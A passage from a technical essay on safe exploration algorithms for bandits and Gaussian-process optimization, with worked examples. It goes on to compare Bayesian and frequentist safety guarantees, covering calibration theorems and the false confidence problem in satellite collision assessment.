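Every allowed action is safe for every point of the ellipsoid, so the action in a given round is safe if θ lies inside that round's ellipsoid. The formula for βₜ comes from a theorem stating that, with probability at least 1 − δ, θ lies inside the ellipsoid in all rounds at once. The probability of any unsafe action during the run is therefore at most δ, whether the run lasts ten rounds or a million. The radius βₜ grows with time, but only like the square root of ln t.

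A designer can also divide δ among the rounds. Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a system whose actions change its state, such as a rover on Mars. The designer knows how the rover moves but not how hazardous each place is. In an episode that begins at time t, the confidence intervals miss the true values with probability at most 6δ/(π²t²). These bounds sum to at most δ over the whole run, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6.

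### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a grid operator can set a price signal x anywhere between −1 and 1. This shifts demand by θx on average, and the operator saves an amount equal to the shift. The line can take a shift of at most 0.3. The true θ is 0.6, so the best setting is 0.5, but the operator knows only that θ is between −1 and 1. (In the notation above, the loss parameter is −θ and B is −1.)

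The initial safe set is |x| ≤ 0.3/1 = 0.3. Suppose the operator alternates between −0.3 and 0.3 while exploring, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1, δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.01. The table shows the formulas' results if the estimate of θ is exactly 0.6.

| Exploratory rounds | Confidence interval for θ | Largest allowed x | Saving lost per round afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.31 to 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.097 |
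| 100 | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.060 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.008 |

After 100 rounds, the highest value in the interval is 0.75, so the operator uses a limit of 0.3/0.75 = 0.40. The operator exceeds the true limit only if the top of the interval falls below 0.6, which would require the estimate to be about 4.5 standard errors too low. An ordinary 95% interval, computed once for a fixed number of rounds, would be 0.6 ± 0.065 instead of 0.6 ± 0.15. Most of the extra width is needed to keep the interval valid in every round.

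### What caution costs

Performance is usually measured by regret, the total reward the system gives up compared with taking the best safe action in every round. For Safe-LUCB, regret depends on the margin Δ between the best safe action and the limit. Amani and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret over T rounds is of order √T if Δ is positive and the system knows it, and of order T^(2/3) if Δ is zero. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

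In the example, the best setting lies exactly on the limit, so Δ is zero, and the allowed set stops short of 0.5 however long the operator explores. Each exploratory round has an average shortfall of 0.3, because the settings −0.3 and 0.3 save nothing on average. Over 10,000 rounds, 100 exploratory rounds would add 30 to the total shortfall, and the remaining rounds would add about 590 if the allowed set then stopped growing. With 1,000 exploratory rounds, these amounts would be 300 and about 210. In general, the shortfall per round after T′ exploratory rounds is of order 1/√T′, so the total over T rounds is of order T′ + T/√T′. This total is smallest when T′ is of order T^(2/3), and it is then also of order T^(2/3).

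Now suppose the equipment can't go beyond 0.35. The best setting is 0.35, and the shift of 0.21 leaves a margin of 0.09. After 150 exploratory rounds, the allowed set includes 0.35 in every run in which the confidence interval contains θ, and caution adds no regret from then on. The exploration needed is proportional to ln T/Δ², which is short compared with T, but halving the margin quadruples it. The remaining regret, of order √T, comes from learning which action is best. Lower bounds show that no algorithm can improve on that rate, even without a safety limit.

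A system that doesn't know its margin Δ has to plan for the worst case and may explore far too long. Amani and colleagues suggest computing a lower bound on Δ during exploration and ending exploration once that bound justifies stopping. This did better in their simulation, but they don't prove a separate regret bound for it.

The T^(2/3) rate comes partly from the method of proof. In the example, every nonzero setting provides information about θ, so the allowed set continues to grow after exploration ends. With 100 exploratory rounds, this growth would reduce the regret from the remaining 9,900 rounds from 590 to roughly 100. In many dimensions, later actions may all point in nearly the same direction and provide little information about other directions, so the proof uses only the exploratory rounds to bound the size of the allowed set. Amani and colleagues leave it open whether a better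 rate is possible. They also simulate a case in which skipping exploration makes regret grow much faster.

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, get a rate of √T in a related problem, where the cost has its own parameter and the system sees a noisy cost each round. They say that the rate doesn't carry over directly to Safe-LUCB's setting except in special cases, such as convex action sets with B equal to the identity matrix. Their regret is of order

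(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) · d√T

where r₀ and c₀ are the reward and cost of an action known to be safe, and τ is the limit on cost. If r₀ is 0.5 and the safe action is 0.1 below the limit, the first factor is 6. If it is only 0.01 below, the factor is 51, because the system can make only tiny changes to the safe action at first.

### Smooth functions: SafeOpt

Many limits aren't linear. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) studies an unknown function f over a finite set of decisions. In one application, the decisions are patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. Each trial of a decision x returns f(x) plus noise, and every trial must satisfy f(x) ≥ h, where h is the safety threshold. The paper's algorithm, SafeOpt, assumes that f changes by at most L per unit of distance between decisions.

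The designer supplies a seed set of decisions known to be safe. Suppose h is 3, L is 1, and trials at a seed show that f is at least 4 there. Then f can't fall below 3 within a distance of 1, so every decision that close is safe. If trials near the edge of this region show that f is at least 3.6 at some decision, the region extends 0.6 beyond it. In symbols, SafeOpt admits x′ if some x that is already in the safe set satisfies

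ℓₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where ℓₜ(x) is the current lower confidence bound on f(x) and d is the distance.

SafeOpt chooses each trial from two kinds of decision in the safe set. Expanders are those where a good result could add new decisions to the set, and potential maximizers are those that might still be the best. It tries whichever of these has the widest confidence interval. With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe, and SafeOpt eventually finds a decision within ε of the best one it can reach. The bound on the time this takes grows with the size of the reachable region and with 1/ε².

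The confidence intervals come from a Gaussian process, which is a Bayesian model, but the guarantee is still condition C. SafeOpt takes the posterior mean and standard deviation and makes the interval wide enough to cover every function whose complexity, measured by a certain norm, is below a stated bound. In the 2015 paper, the interval extends √βₜ standard deviations either way, with βₜ = 2B + 300γₜ ln³(t/δ). B bounds the squared norm, and γₜ measures how much t observations could reveal about the function. If B and γₜ are both 1 and δ is 0.05, √βₜ is about 211 in the tenth round. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) uses a later formula, which gives about 4 standard deviations for the same values and noise of size 1.

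SafeOpt may never find the best safe decision overall. Suppose the decisions lie along a line, and two safe regions have an unsafe point z between them. From a safe decision x in the first region, the rule reaches a distance of at most (f(x) − h)/L. Since f can't fall faster than L and is below h at z, z is further away than that, and the second region is further still. The rule couldn't reach the second region even if the system knew f exactly at every decision in the first. With more dimensions, there may be a safe way around the unsafe decisions. Otherwise, the designer has to include a seed in the second region.

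StageOpt, introduced in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2018), expands the safe region first and then looks for the best decision. The paper still measures success only against decisions reachable from the seed set, as does *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). SafeOpt's expanders and maximizers are still in use. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), for example, applies them to wireless networks. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) instead adapts Safe-LUCB's two phases to Gaussian processes. Its algorithm explores at random inside an initial safe set until the expanded set contains the best safe action with high probability.

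### Limits on a total, a lottery or a single action

*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) starts from a baseline arm whose expected reward is at least b₀, and requires every round's expected reward to be at least a slightly lower level b. The system can therefore give up b₀ − b of expected reward in each round to explore, which it does by mixing the baseline with a random exploratory arm. If the arms are combinations of drugs, the mixture is itself a combination, so each agent receives a little of the new treatment. A portfolio would instead give a few agents the whole untested treatment.

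The budget determines how large a share of the mixture the exploratory arm can have. If that arm's expected reward could be as low as −1, with b₀ = 1 and b = 0.9, its share w must satisfy (1 − w) − w ≥ 0.9, so w can be at most 5%. As the data accumulate, the system can replace the baseline with better arms that it has shown to be safe. Its regret is of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor.

Khezeli and Bitar compare this with conservative bandits, whose limit 1 − α applies only to the running total. Suppose a method keeps the expected reward in round t above (1 − α)b₀ with probability at least 1 − δₜ, and the δₜ add up to at most δ. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every round stays above that level, so the running total always stays above its limit too. A conservative bandit can still fall below that level in a single round, because whether it may take an action depends on its past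 rewards as well as on the evidence about that action.

A constraint can also apply to the average over a lottery of actions in a single round. Pacchiano and colleagues study both this version and the stricter one that limits every action, which they find often makes a system too cautious. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, object to the relaxed version with a two-arm example. One arm has an expected reward of 1/2 and no risk, and the other has a reward of 1 and a risk of 1, the highest possible. If the average risk may be at most 0.1, the best lottery gives the risky arm a 10% chance, so about 100 out of 1,000 agents receive it. A limit on total risk has the same effect, since the best plan then gives the risky arm to 100 agents and the safe one to the rest.

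Bayesian safety also allows lotteries of this kind, but it constrains the average under the system's beliefs, whereas Pacchiano and colleagues constrain the true average.

### Counting violations instead of forbidding them

All the methods so far need a safe place to start. Chen and colleagues remove this requirement by allowing a limited number of unsafe rounds. Their algorithm plays each arm once. In each later round, it excludes any arm whose lower confidence bound on risk is above the limit, then picks the remaining arm with the highest upper bound on reward. The method is "doubly optimistic" because it treats each arm's risk as being as low, and its reward as high, as the confidence bounds allow.

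The algorithm plays an arm that exceeds the limit by Γ on the order of (ln T)/Γ² times before the evidence rules it out. An arm that exceeds the limit by 0.1 is therefore played about four times as often as one that exceeds it by 0.2. Over a long run, unsafe rounds become very rare. But if any arm is unsafe, at least one agent will receive it, because the algorithm starts by trying every arm.

Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) extend the idea to linear problems in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*. They measure total violation by adding up the amounts by which actions exceed the limit, without letting a very safe round cancel an unsafe one. They prove that for every method there is some problem on which either the regret or the total violation is at least of order √T, even if the problem would be easy with known limits. A method that never violates the limit therefore has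 regret of at least that order on such a problem. If violations smaller than some fixed ε don't count, their algorithm reduces both quantities to order ln²T.

They give two reasons for accepting small violations. First, many limits are somewhat arbitrary, since a slightly larger drop in a liver-function score has almost the same effect on the patient. Second, the limit usually applies to an average, so some patients have harmful side effects even when the system stays within it. Both are fair points about drug doses, but the first is weak where harm begins abruptly at a threshold. Adding up the violations also treats 1,000 violations of 0.01 the same as 10 violations of 1, though the 10 larger ones may be much worse for the people affected.

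### Sampling instead of searching the confidence set

Choosing the best pair of action and parameter can take a lot of computation. Thompson sampling, an older approach, avoids this search by drawing one plausible parameter at random and taking the action that would be best if it were true. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) extends this to unknown limits by adding a random noise vector to the reward estimate and subtracting the same vector from each constraint estimate. This gives the best safe action a constant chance of looking both allowed and attractive.

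A randomly altered limit may be too loose, so sampling alone doesn't make an action safe. Gangrade and Saligrama offer three versions:

- S-COLTS needs a known safe action. It moves the sampled action towards the safe one until it passes a safety check, and with high probability it never violates the limit.
- E-COLTS needs only some action strictly inside the limits to exist. It adds a little forced exploration and allows violations totalling order √T.
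- R-COLTS needs only some action that meets the limits to exist. It draws several samples each round, keeps the one that promises the highest reward, and also allows violations of order √T.

The new versions require less computation than earlier methods that tolerate violations in linear problems. Those methods must solve an NP-hard problem in every round, which becomes impractical as problems grow. The new versions need only linear constraints, apart from any that define the available actions. Their regret bounds are worse than the best bounds for optimistic methods by a factor of about √d, but match those of earlier practical methods that forbid violations.

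### Limits on what actually happens

Dragazis and Pacchiano use the same recipe to enforce their limit on realised toxicity. A dose x has a known strength g(x), which rises from 0 at no dose to 1 at full dose. Toxicity is g(x) times the sum of the patient's mean toxicity at full dose, m, and a noise term. The system may give a dose if

g(x) · ( m + κ√(2 ln(1/δ)) ) ≤ τ

where κ bounds the noise and τ is the toxicity limit. The second term in the brackets is the allowance for bad luck.

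Suppose m = 0.5, τ = 0.5, κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. A limit on mean toxicity would permit the full dose, but if the noise is symmetric, about half the patients would then exceed τ. The stricter rule permits a strength of 0.5/0.745, or about 0.67. It guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of such patients exceed τ. If the noise is normal, about 0.7% do.

Because m is unknown, the system uses the highest value in its confidence set, which depends on the patient's medical measurements. At the start, this is the largest value the model allows. If that value is 1, the first patient can get a strength of at most 0.40. The regret is of order d√T, as in an ordinary linear bandit. Dragazis and Pacchiano also report far fewer violations in their experiments than with methods that limit only the expected cost.

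### What each method must be told in advance

None of these guarantees uses a prior, but the designer still has to supply a good deal of information.

| Method | Safe starting point | Other information needed | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-LUCB | small actions, given the bound S | B, c, L and the noise level, plus Δ for the √T rate | expected cost of every action |
| SafeOpt | seed set | type of smoothness, norm bound, L and the noise level | expected outcome of every trial |
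| Mixing with a baseline arm | baseline arm and a lower bound on its reward | bounds on the parameter and noise | expected reward in each round |
| Doubly optimistic, separate arms | none | rewards and risks lie between 0 and 1, and a safe arm exists | number of unsafe rounds |
| R-COLTS | none | bounds on the parameters and noise, and a safe action exists | total size of violations |
| Realised-cost bandit | zero dose | dose-response curve and bounds on the parameters and noise | each patient's actual toxicity |

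Dragazis and Pacchiano's model assumes that a zero dose has no toxicity, which gives their method a safe action to start from, although they say it needs no prior knowledge of one. Safe-LUCB likewise gets its starting set from the bound S, so choosing a large S out of caution slows learning. If the grid operator had assumed that θ could be as large as 2 in either direction, the first settings would have been limited to 0.15, and each exploratory round would have provided a quarter as much information about θ.

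## How often is an action that is safe by belief safe in fact?

Bayesian safety depends on the system's beliefs, unlike a guarantee built on confidence sets, so how often its safety judgments are correct depends on the true values. If those values are distributed as the prior assumes, the probabilities of safety that the system assigns match how often actions are safe on average, but they may not match for one particular true value.

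### If the truth comes from the prior

Suppose nature draws θ from the system's own prior, and θ then generates the data as the model assumes. Let D be the advantage of the chosen arm over the default, m(aₜ, θ) − m(0, θ). Bayesian safety means that E[D | Iₜ] ≥ 0 for every possible record Iₜ. Averaging over all truths and all records gives

E[D] = E[ E[D | Iₜ] ] ≥ 0

so over many problems drawn from the prior, agents do at least as well on average as they would have with the default.

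Posterior probabilities work the same way. Across all the records after which the system gives the chosen arm a 19% probability of being worse than the default, the arm is worse with probability 0.19, because that is the probability given each record. In a long series of independent problems, about 19% of such choices will turn out worse. Probabilities that match frequencies like this are called calibrated. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, part of the documentation for the Bayesian statistics program Stan, explains how programmers use this fact to test software. They draw a parameter from the prior, simulate data from it and compute a posterior. If the program works, its 90% intervals contain the drawn parameter 90% of the time.

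In the 20-trial example, condition A lets the system offer the new option after 10 or more successes. Under the uniform prior, all 21 possible counts are equally likely, so this posterior-mean rule approves the option in 11/21, or 52%, of runs. The posterior then gives these probabilities that the option's true success rate is below the default's 0.5:

| Successes in 20 trials | Probability that the option is worse than the default |
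|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
| 11 | 33% |
| 12 | 19% |
| 13 | 9.5% |
| 14 | 3.9% |
| 15 | 1.3% |
| 16 | 0.4% |
| 17 to 20 | under 0.1% each |

The eleven probabilities add up to 1.175, so their average is 10.7%. About one approval in nine is therefore a mistake, even though the prior is exactly right and every approval was Bayesian-safe.

### If the truth is fixed

Now suppose the option's true success rate is 0.45. The chance of exactly k successes is

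C(20, k) · 0.45ᵏ · 0.55²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to place k successes among 20 trials. This gives 15.9% for 10 successes, 11.9% for 11, 7.3% for 12, 3.7% for 13, 1.5% for 14, 0.5% for 15 and 0.15% for 16 or more. Together they come to 41%, which is how often the posterior-mean rule approves an option that is worse than the default. The Hoeffding rule needs 16 successes, so it makes this mistake in only 0.15% of runs.

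The same sum for other true rates gives the following approval frequencies:

| True success rate | A: posterior mean at least 0.5 | B: posterior probability at least 95% | C: Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 24% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 0.45 | 41% | 2.1% | 0.15% |
| just below 0.50 | 59% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.60 | 87% | 25% | 5.1% |
| 0.70 | 98% | 61% | 24% |

Rule B does not quite keep its error rate to 5% at every true rate. Its definition applies the 5% to the posterior after each approval and doesn't limit how often the rule approves an option whose true rate is 0.499.

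The Hoeffding rule has a low error rate, but it often rejects a good option. If the true rate is 0.6, it rejects the option in 95% of runs. Suppose the system decides once, after 20 trials, and then serves 1,000 agents. At that rate, rejecting the option means 100 fewer successes, so the Hoeffding rule loses about 95 successes on average and the posterior-mean rule about 13. If the true rate is 0.45, the posterior-mean rule loses about 20 successes and the Hoeffding rule less than one.

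Which rule is better overall depends on how likely each of these rates is. Under the uniform prior, a system that knew θ would gain 125 successes per 1,000 agents compared with always using the default. The posterior-mean rule gains 119 and the Hoeffding rule 87. The posterior-mean rule gets most of the possible benefit because when it wrongly picks an option, that option is usually only slightly worse than the default. At any fixed θ, its expected loss is at most about 25 successes per 1,000 agents. A loss that small would still matter in an application where a slightly worse option does serious damage.

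### A guarantee for every prior

A designer who doesn't trust any single prior might ask for an average guarantee that holds under every prior. This is the same as a guarantee for every fixed truth.

Suppose the designer fixes a rule in advance, and let g(θ) be its expected advantage over the default when the truth is θ. The guarantee requires the average of g(θ) to be at least 0 under every prior. If a prior puts all its weight on a single point θ₀, that average is g(θ₀). Since θ₀ could be any point, g must be at least 0 everywhere. Conversely, if g is at least 0 everywhere, so is its average under any prior. By the same argument, if the probability of an unsafe choice is at most δ under every prior, it is at most δ at every θ, as condition C requires.

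The rule has to stay the same while the prior varies, because giving a Bayesian system a different prior changes its rule. A system certain that θ is 0.45 would never approve the option, but we can't infer from this how a system with a uniform prior behaves when θ is 0.45.

In the 20-trial example, only a rule that never approves the new option can meet the expectation version of this guarantee or meet condition C with certainty. For example, at θ = 0.45 the expected advantage is −0.05 × 0.41, or about −0.02, for the posterior-mean rule and about −0.00008 for the Hoeffding rule.

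### When more data bring the two together

With enough data, posterior probabilities often do behave like frequencies for a fixed truth. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives conditions for this. The model must have a fixed, finite number of parameters and include the truth, the likelihood must be smooth, and the data must be able to distinguish different parameter values. The prior must also have a positive, continuous density around the true value θ₀. The posterior then approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable. With n independent observations its variance is about

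1 / (n · I(θ₀))

where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one observation reveals about the parameter. Across repeated samples, the maximum-likelihood estimate varies around θ₀ with the same variance. An interval that has 95% posterior probability therefore also contains θ₀ in about 95% of repeated samples. For a success rate, the variance is θ₀(1 − θ₀)/n.

In the example, rule B's error rate at the boundary (θ = 0.5) is 5.8% with 20 trials and 4.4% with 100, and it approaches 5% as the number of trials grows. The posterior-mean rule's error rate at θ = 0.45 falls from 41% with 20 trials to about 18% with 100 and under 0.1% with 1,000. But at any sample size, this rule still approves the worse option about half the time if the true rate is close enough to 0.5.

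The theorem can fail when the unknown has infinitely many dimensions, for example when it is a whole probability distribution. David Freedman showed in 1963 that a posterior can then converge on the wrong distribution, even if the prior gave positive probability to every neighbourhood of the right one. In 1986 Persi Diaconis and Freedman gave an example much closer to ordinary statistics. They estimated the centre of a set of measurements whose error distribution was also unknown, using a standard kind of prior, and showed that the posterior could keep swinging between two wrong values however much data they had. In 1999 Freedman described simple infinite-dimensional models in which posterior intervals don't have the right coverage.

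Even when each arm of a bandit has only one parameter, the theorem can fail to apply, because it requires data on each arm to keep arriving. The greedy algorithm that Banihashem and colleagues studied may stop choosing a good arm while its posterior for that arm is still wrong.

### The well-calibrated Bayesian

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved a calibration theorem that does not require independent repetitions of the same problem. His example is a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and sees the outcome the next day. The forecaster's beliefs are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability, and he updates them on everything he has seen.

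Someone now picks a set of test days. They may use any rule, as long as they decide whether to include a day before its outcome is known. Let pₖ be the share of test days up to day k on which it rained, and πₖ the average forecast for those days. The theorem states that if the test set grows without limit, then

pₖ − πₖ → 0

with probability one. Choosing the days with a forecast near 30% gives the usual meaning of calibration, that it rains on about 30% of them.

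The "probability one" in the theorem is the forecaster's own probability, so a coherent forecaster must be certain that he will be calibrated in the long run, whether or not he will be. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who states a median for each day's maximum temperature and finds that 80% of the temperatures are above it. He believed that each day's temperature had an independent 50% chance of being above his median, so he has to treat the whole record as bad luck. Adjusting his forecasts to correct the error would be incoherent.

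Dawid does identify a case where the forecaster will in fact be calibrated. If the data come from one of the forecaster's models, that model has finitely many parameters, and the prior covers all their possible values, the forecasts approach the true probabilities under weak conditions. One of Dawid's examples is the uniform prior on a success rate, which forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r successes in n trials. This formula gave 13/22 after 12 successes in 20. If successes tended to follow successes, these forecasts could still look calibrated over all trials, but not over only the trials that follow a success.

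Even real calibration is a limited guarantee. A forecaster who always states the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated but of little use for planning a picnic. The theorem also concerns an infinite sequence, so it doesn't limit errors among the first 20,000 agents. And a bandit system can check its forecasts of success against results, but not its forecasts of safety, because it never directly observes whether an arm's true success rate was above 0.5.

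Dawid concluded that a forecaster should treat his own beliefs like any other statistical system and replace them when they clearly conflict with the record, even though this is incoherent. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but not this conclusion. He wrote that coherence is a mild requirement of consistency and was never meant to ensure that beliefs fit the world. For example, someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. Kadane also pointed out that the theorem assumes people can state in advance how they would respond to every possible future discovery, which nobody can do, and that no finite record can contradict a claim about a limit.

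Oakes (1985) showed that a better prior can't solve the problem. For any coherent forecaster, he constructed a world in which calibration fails because the chance of rain depends on the forecast. When the forecast is 30%, for instance, the chance is 80%. Forecasts don't affect real weather, but a navigation app does affect traffic on the roads it sends drivers down.

### Satellites and noisy tracking

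For satellite operators, the gap between belief and frequency can be very large. When tracking data predict that two objects will pass close to each other, an operator has to decide whether to move one of them. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017; journal version 2019) examines the collision probability that many operators use for this decision.

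Let R be the combined radius of the two objects, D the estimated distance between them at closest approach, and S the standard deviation of the tracking error in each direction. The usual calculation puts a normal distribution around the estimated relative position and adds up the probability within distance R of a direct hit. This is a posterior probability under a flat prior, which treats all relative positions as equally likely beforehand. If S is several times R, it is approximately

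p ≈ (R² / 2S²) · exp(−D² / 2S²)

For a combined radius of 10 metres and an estimated miss of 50 metres, the full calculation gives:

| Tracking error S | Computed collision probability |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.001% |
| 35 m | 1.5% |
| 200 m | 0.12% |
| 1,600 m | 0.002% |

The top and bottom rows have nearly the same probability for opposite reasons. With an error of 10 metres, the probability is low because there is good evidence that the objects will miss. With an error of 1,600 metres, there is almost no evidence either way, and the probability is low because the posterior is spread over an area far larger than the collision zone. Engineers call this effect probability dilution.

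The computed probability of a collision is highest when the estimate is a direct hit, and even then it is only about R²/2S². If S is 10 times R, the computed probability of a miss is always at least 99.5%, even when the objects are about to collide. Staying on course passes condition B at δ = 0.05 regardless of the data whenever S is more than about 3.1 times R.

Operators know that a collision is far worse than an unnecessary manoeuvre, so they act on much smaller probabilities. This is closer to condition A. If a collision costs 10,000 times as much as a manoeuvre, moving has the better expected result whenever the probability is above 10⁻⁴. But a fixed threshold doesn't give a fixed chance of catching a real collision. Suppose the objects are on course for a direct hit. Over repeated tracking with fresh errors, exp(−D²/2S²) is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The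 computed probability therefore exceeds a threshold T with probability

1 − 2TS²/R²

or never, if this is negative. At the upper NASA threshold that Balch and colleagues examine, 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, the chance of detection is 91% when S is 10R and 65% when S is 20R. Above about 34R it is zero. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, the operator can't detect a collision at this threshold until the tracking error is below about 170 metres.

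Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, simulate 10,000 predictions of a direct hit, with S at 100 metres and R at 10. The computed collision probability is below 10⁻⁴, a common threshold for dismissing a warning, in 2% of them. An operator who took the threshold to mean one missed collision in 10,000 would be wrong by a factor of 200. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, apply the same detection formula to warnings that three NASA missions received between 2021 and 2024. With a threshold of 10⁻⁴ and a decision one day ahead, average detection was 71% for Terra, 70% for NOAA 20 and 39% for the Fermi telescope. Adding up the collision probabilities instead would suggest that manoeuvres removed 91%, 67% and 46% of the risk, respectively.

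### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues argue that dilution is one case of a general problem. Their theorem applies to any method that turns data into a probability distribution for θ with a bounded density. Choose any true value θ, any α and any p, both strictly between 0 and 1. There is then a set A that doesn't contain θ, and yet

Pr( the distribution gives A probability at least 1 − α | θ ) ≥ p

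For example, with α = 0.01 and p = 0.99, there is a false statement that receives at least 99% belief in at least 99% of runs.

The proof is short. Because the density is bounded, a small enough neighbourhood around the true value has very little probability. The region outside that neighbourhood therefore has almost all the probability, even though it doesn't contain the true value.

After 20 trials with a uniform prior, the posterior density is never above 21, so an interval of width 0.05/21, or about 0.0024, never has more than 5% posterior probability. If the true rate θ is 0.45, the false statement that θ lies outside an interval of this width around 0.45 will get at least 95% belief in every run. More trials allow a higher density, so the interval must be narrower, but such an interval always exists. This doesn't contradict the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which applies to an interval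 that stays fixed as the number of trials grows.

*False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) stresses that the theorem only proves that affected statements exist, and Balch and colleagues agree that users have to check case by case whether those statements matter. Nobody bases a safety decision on whether a success rate lies outside an interval of width 0.0024. The satellite case matters because the dangerous region is small compared with the uncertainty. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, finds that, roughly, the affected statements are those that place the truth outside a convex set, such as a disc. "The satellites will miss" is such a statement. "The option succeeds at least half the time" is much less prone to false confidence, since the unsafe rates fill half the range, and rule B's error rate stays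 near 5% in the table above.

Balch and colleagues blame the additivity of probability, which requires any belief not assigned to "collision" to be assigned to "no collision", even when the data support neither. They propose using confidence regions instead. The operator draws an ellipsoid around each object's estimated position and manoeuvres whenever the two ellipsoids come within the objects' combined radius of each other. With ellipsoids of four standard deviations, the chance of missing a real collision is at most 0.227% if the errors are normal and unbiased. Under this rule, noisier tracking makes the ellipsoids larger and so leads to more manoeuvres rather than fewer.

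### The replies

The main Bayesian reply is that the theorem concerns how often the operator will be misled when a collision is going to happen, whereas the collision probability concerns how many warnings like this one end in a collision. Suppose the true relative positions are spread evenly over the area in which operators look for close approaches. Then among 1,000 warnings with a computed probability of 0.5%, about five will end in a collision, as the calibration argument implies. Balch and colleagues allow for something like this in a footnote, saying that a posterior built on a prior of real frequencies is arguably a frequency itself.

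The reply works only if the flat prior describes real encounters. Morris and colleagues doubt that it does, because having no reason to prefer one position doesn't show that all positions occur equally often. Carpenter and colleagues find that limiting the flat prior to the area operators actually screen usually makes little difference. They also try to estimate a prior from past encounters but get surprisingly small values, which they suspect come from a numerical problem. Morris and colleagues get such a poor fit with the same method that they suspect a mistake in their own implementation. There are also too few actual collisions to settle the matter. Carpenter and colleagues count only one that operators failed to prevent, between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 in 2009.

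Statisticians who reject priors also objected. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agree that the posterior misleads in this case but argue that a confidence distribution avoids the problem. It looks like a posterior, but its one-sided statements have the right error rates whatever the true value is. In one of their examples, a collision occurs below a distance of 2, the true distance is 1.99, the estimate is 5 and the tracking error is 2.5. The posterior probability of a collision is just under 5%, so staying on course would pass condition B. The confidence distribution assigns 22% confidence to a collision.

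Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, answer that confidence distributions also suffer from false confidence. In their simulation, the true distance is 2, but the confidence assigned to the false statement that it is below 1.5 or above 2.5 tends to be high. They concede that an operator cares only about the one-sided question, which the confidence distribution handles correctly, but say that the distribution shouldn't then be treated as able to answer every question. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) objects that the false confidence theorem requires a bounded density, while this confidence distribution puts positive probability on a distance of exactly zero. The objection is valid for the theorem but doesn't change the simulation result.

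The lump is hard to accept as a belief. In the example with an estimate of 5, it puts a probability of exp(−2), or about 14%, on the distance being exactly zero. That figure does make sense as an error rate, because an estimate at least this far away would occur in 14% of direct hits. *Comments on "Confidence distribution, the frequentist distribution estimator of a parameter"* (2012) already contained a similar Bayesian complaint, that such methods try to produce a posterior without choosing a prior. Balch and colleagues accept that their theorem does not answer the old criticism that methods with good error rates can give plainly counterintuitive results.

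NASA's analysts defend collision probability mostly on practical grounds. Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, admit that it can create a false sense of safety when tracking is poor. But they conclude that operators should treat diluted probabilities like any others, partly because there are practical reasons to assume no collision until the data suggest one.

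An alternative to calculating a collision probability is to test whether the data are compatible with a collision. Carpenter and colleagues developed this test from Elkantassi and Davison's *Space Oddity?* (2021), which draws inferences about the miss distance directly. For a direct hit, the test's p-value is exp(−D²/2S²), which is the collision probability formula without its factor R²/2S². If the error model is right, an operator who moves whenever the p-value is at least 0.0001 will detect 99.99% of direct hits at any level of tracking error. According to Morris and colleagues, preliminary NASA estimates suggest that this would require about eight times as many manoeuvres as now. They note that a p-value threshold of 0.1 or higher would match or exceed the detection rates of current practice. NASA's *Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024), an appendix to its handbook for operators, keeps collision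 probability as the measure for its requirements.

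## What becomes of each guarantee when its assumptions are false?

The miss-distance test for satellites detects 99.99% of direct hits only if the tracking errors follow the assumed normal distribution. Every guarantee described so far depends on a similar assumption. Misspecification means that the truth lies outside what the prior or the model's assumptions allow. The failure probability δ limits how often noise misleads a system whose assumptions are true, but it doesn't account for the chance that those assumptions are false.

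### Two small failures

The four-arm example opened with a lottery that puts 1/3 on an arm with a believed mean of 2 and 2/3 on an arm with a believed mean of −1. If the first arm really averages 0.5, agents get

1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × (−1) = −0.5

on average, while the system certifies an expected reward of 0. (Each arm's reward is fixed within a run, so "averages" refers to many runs, such as the same app starting up in many cities.)

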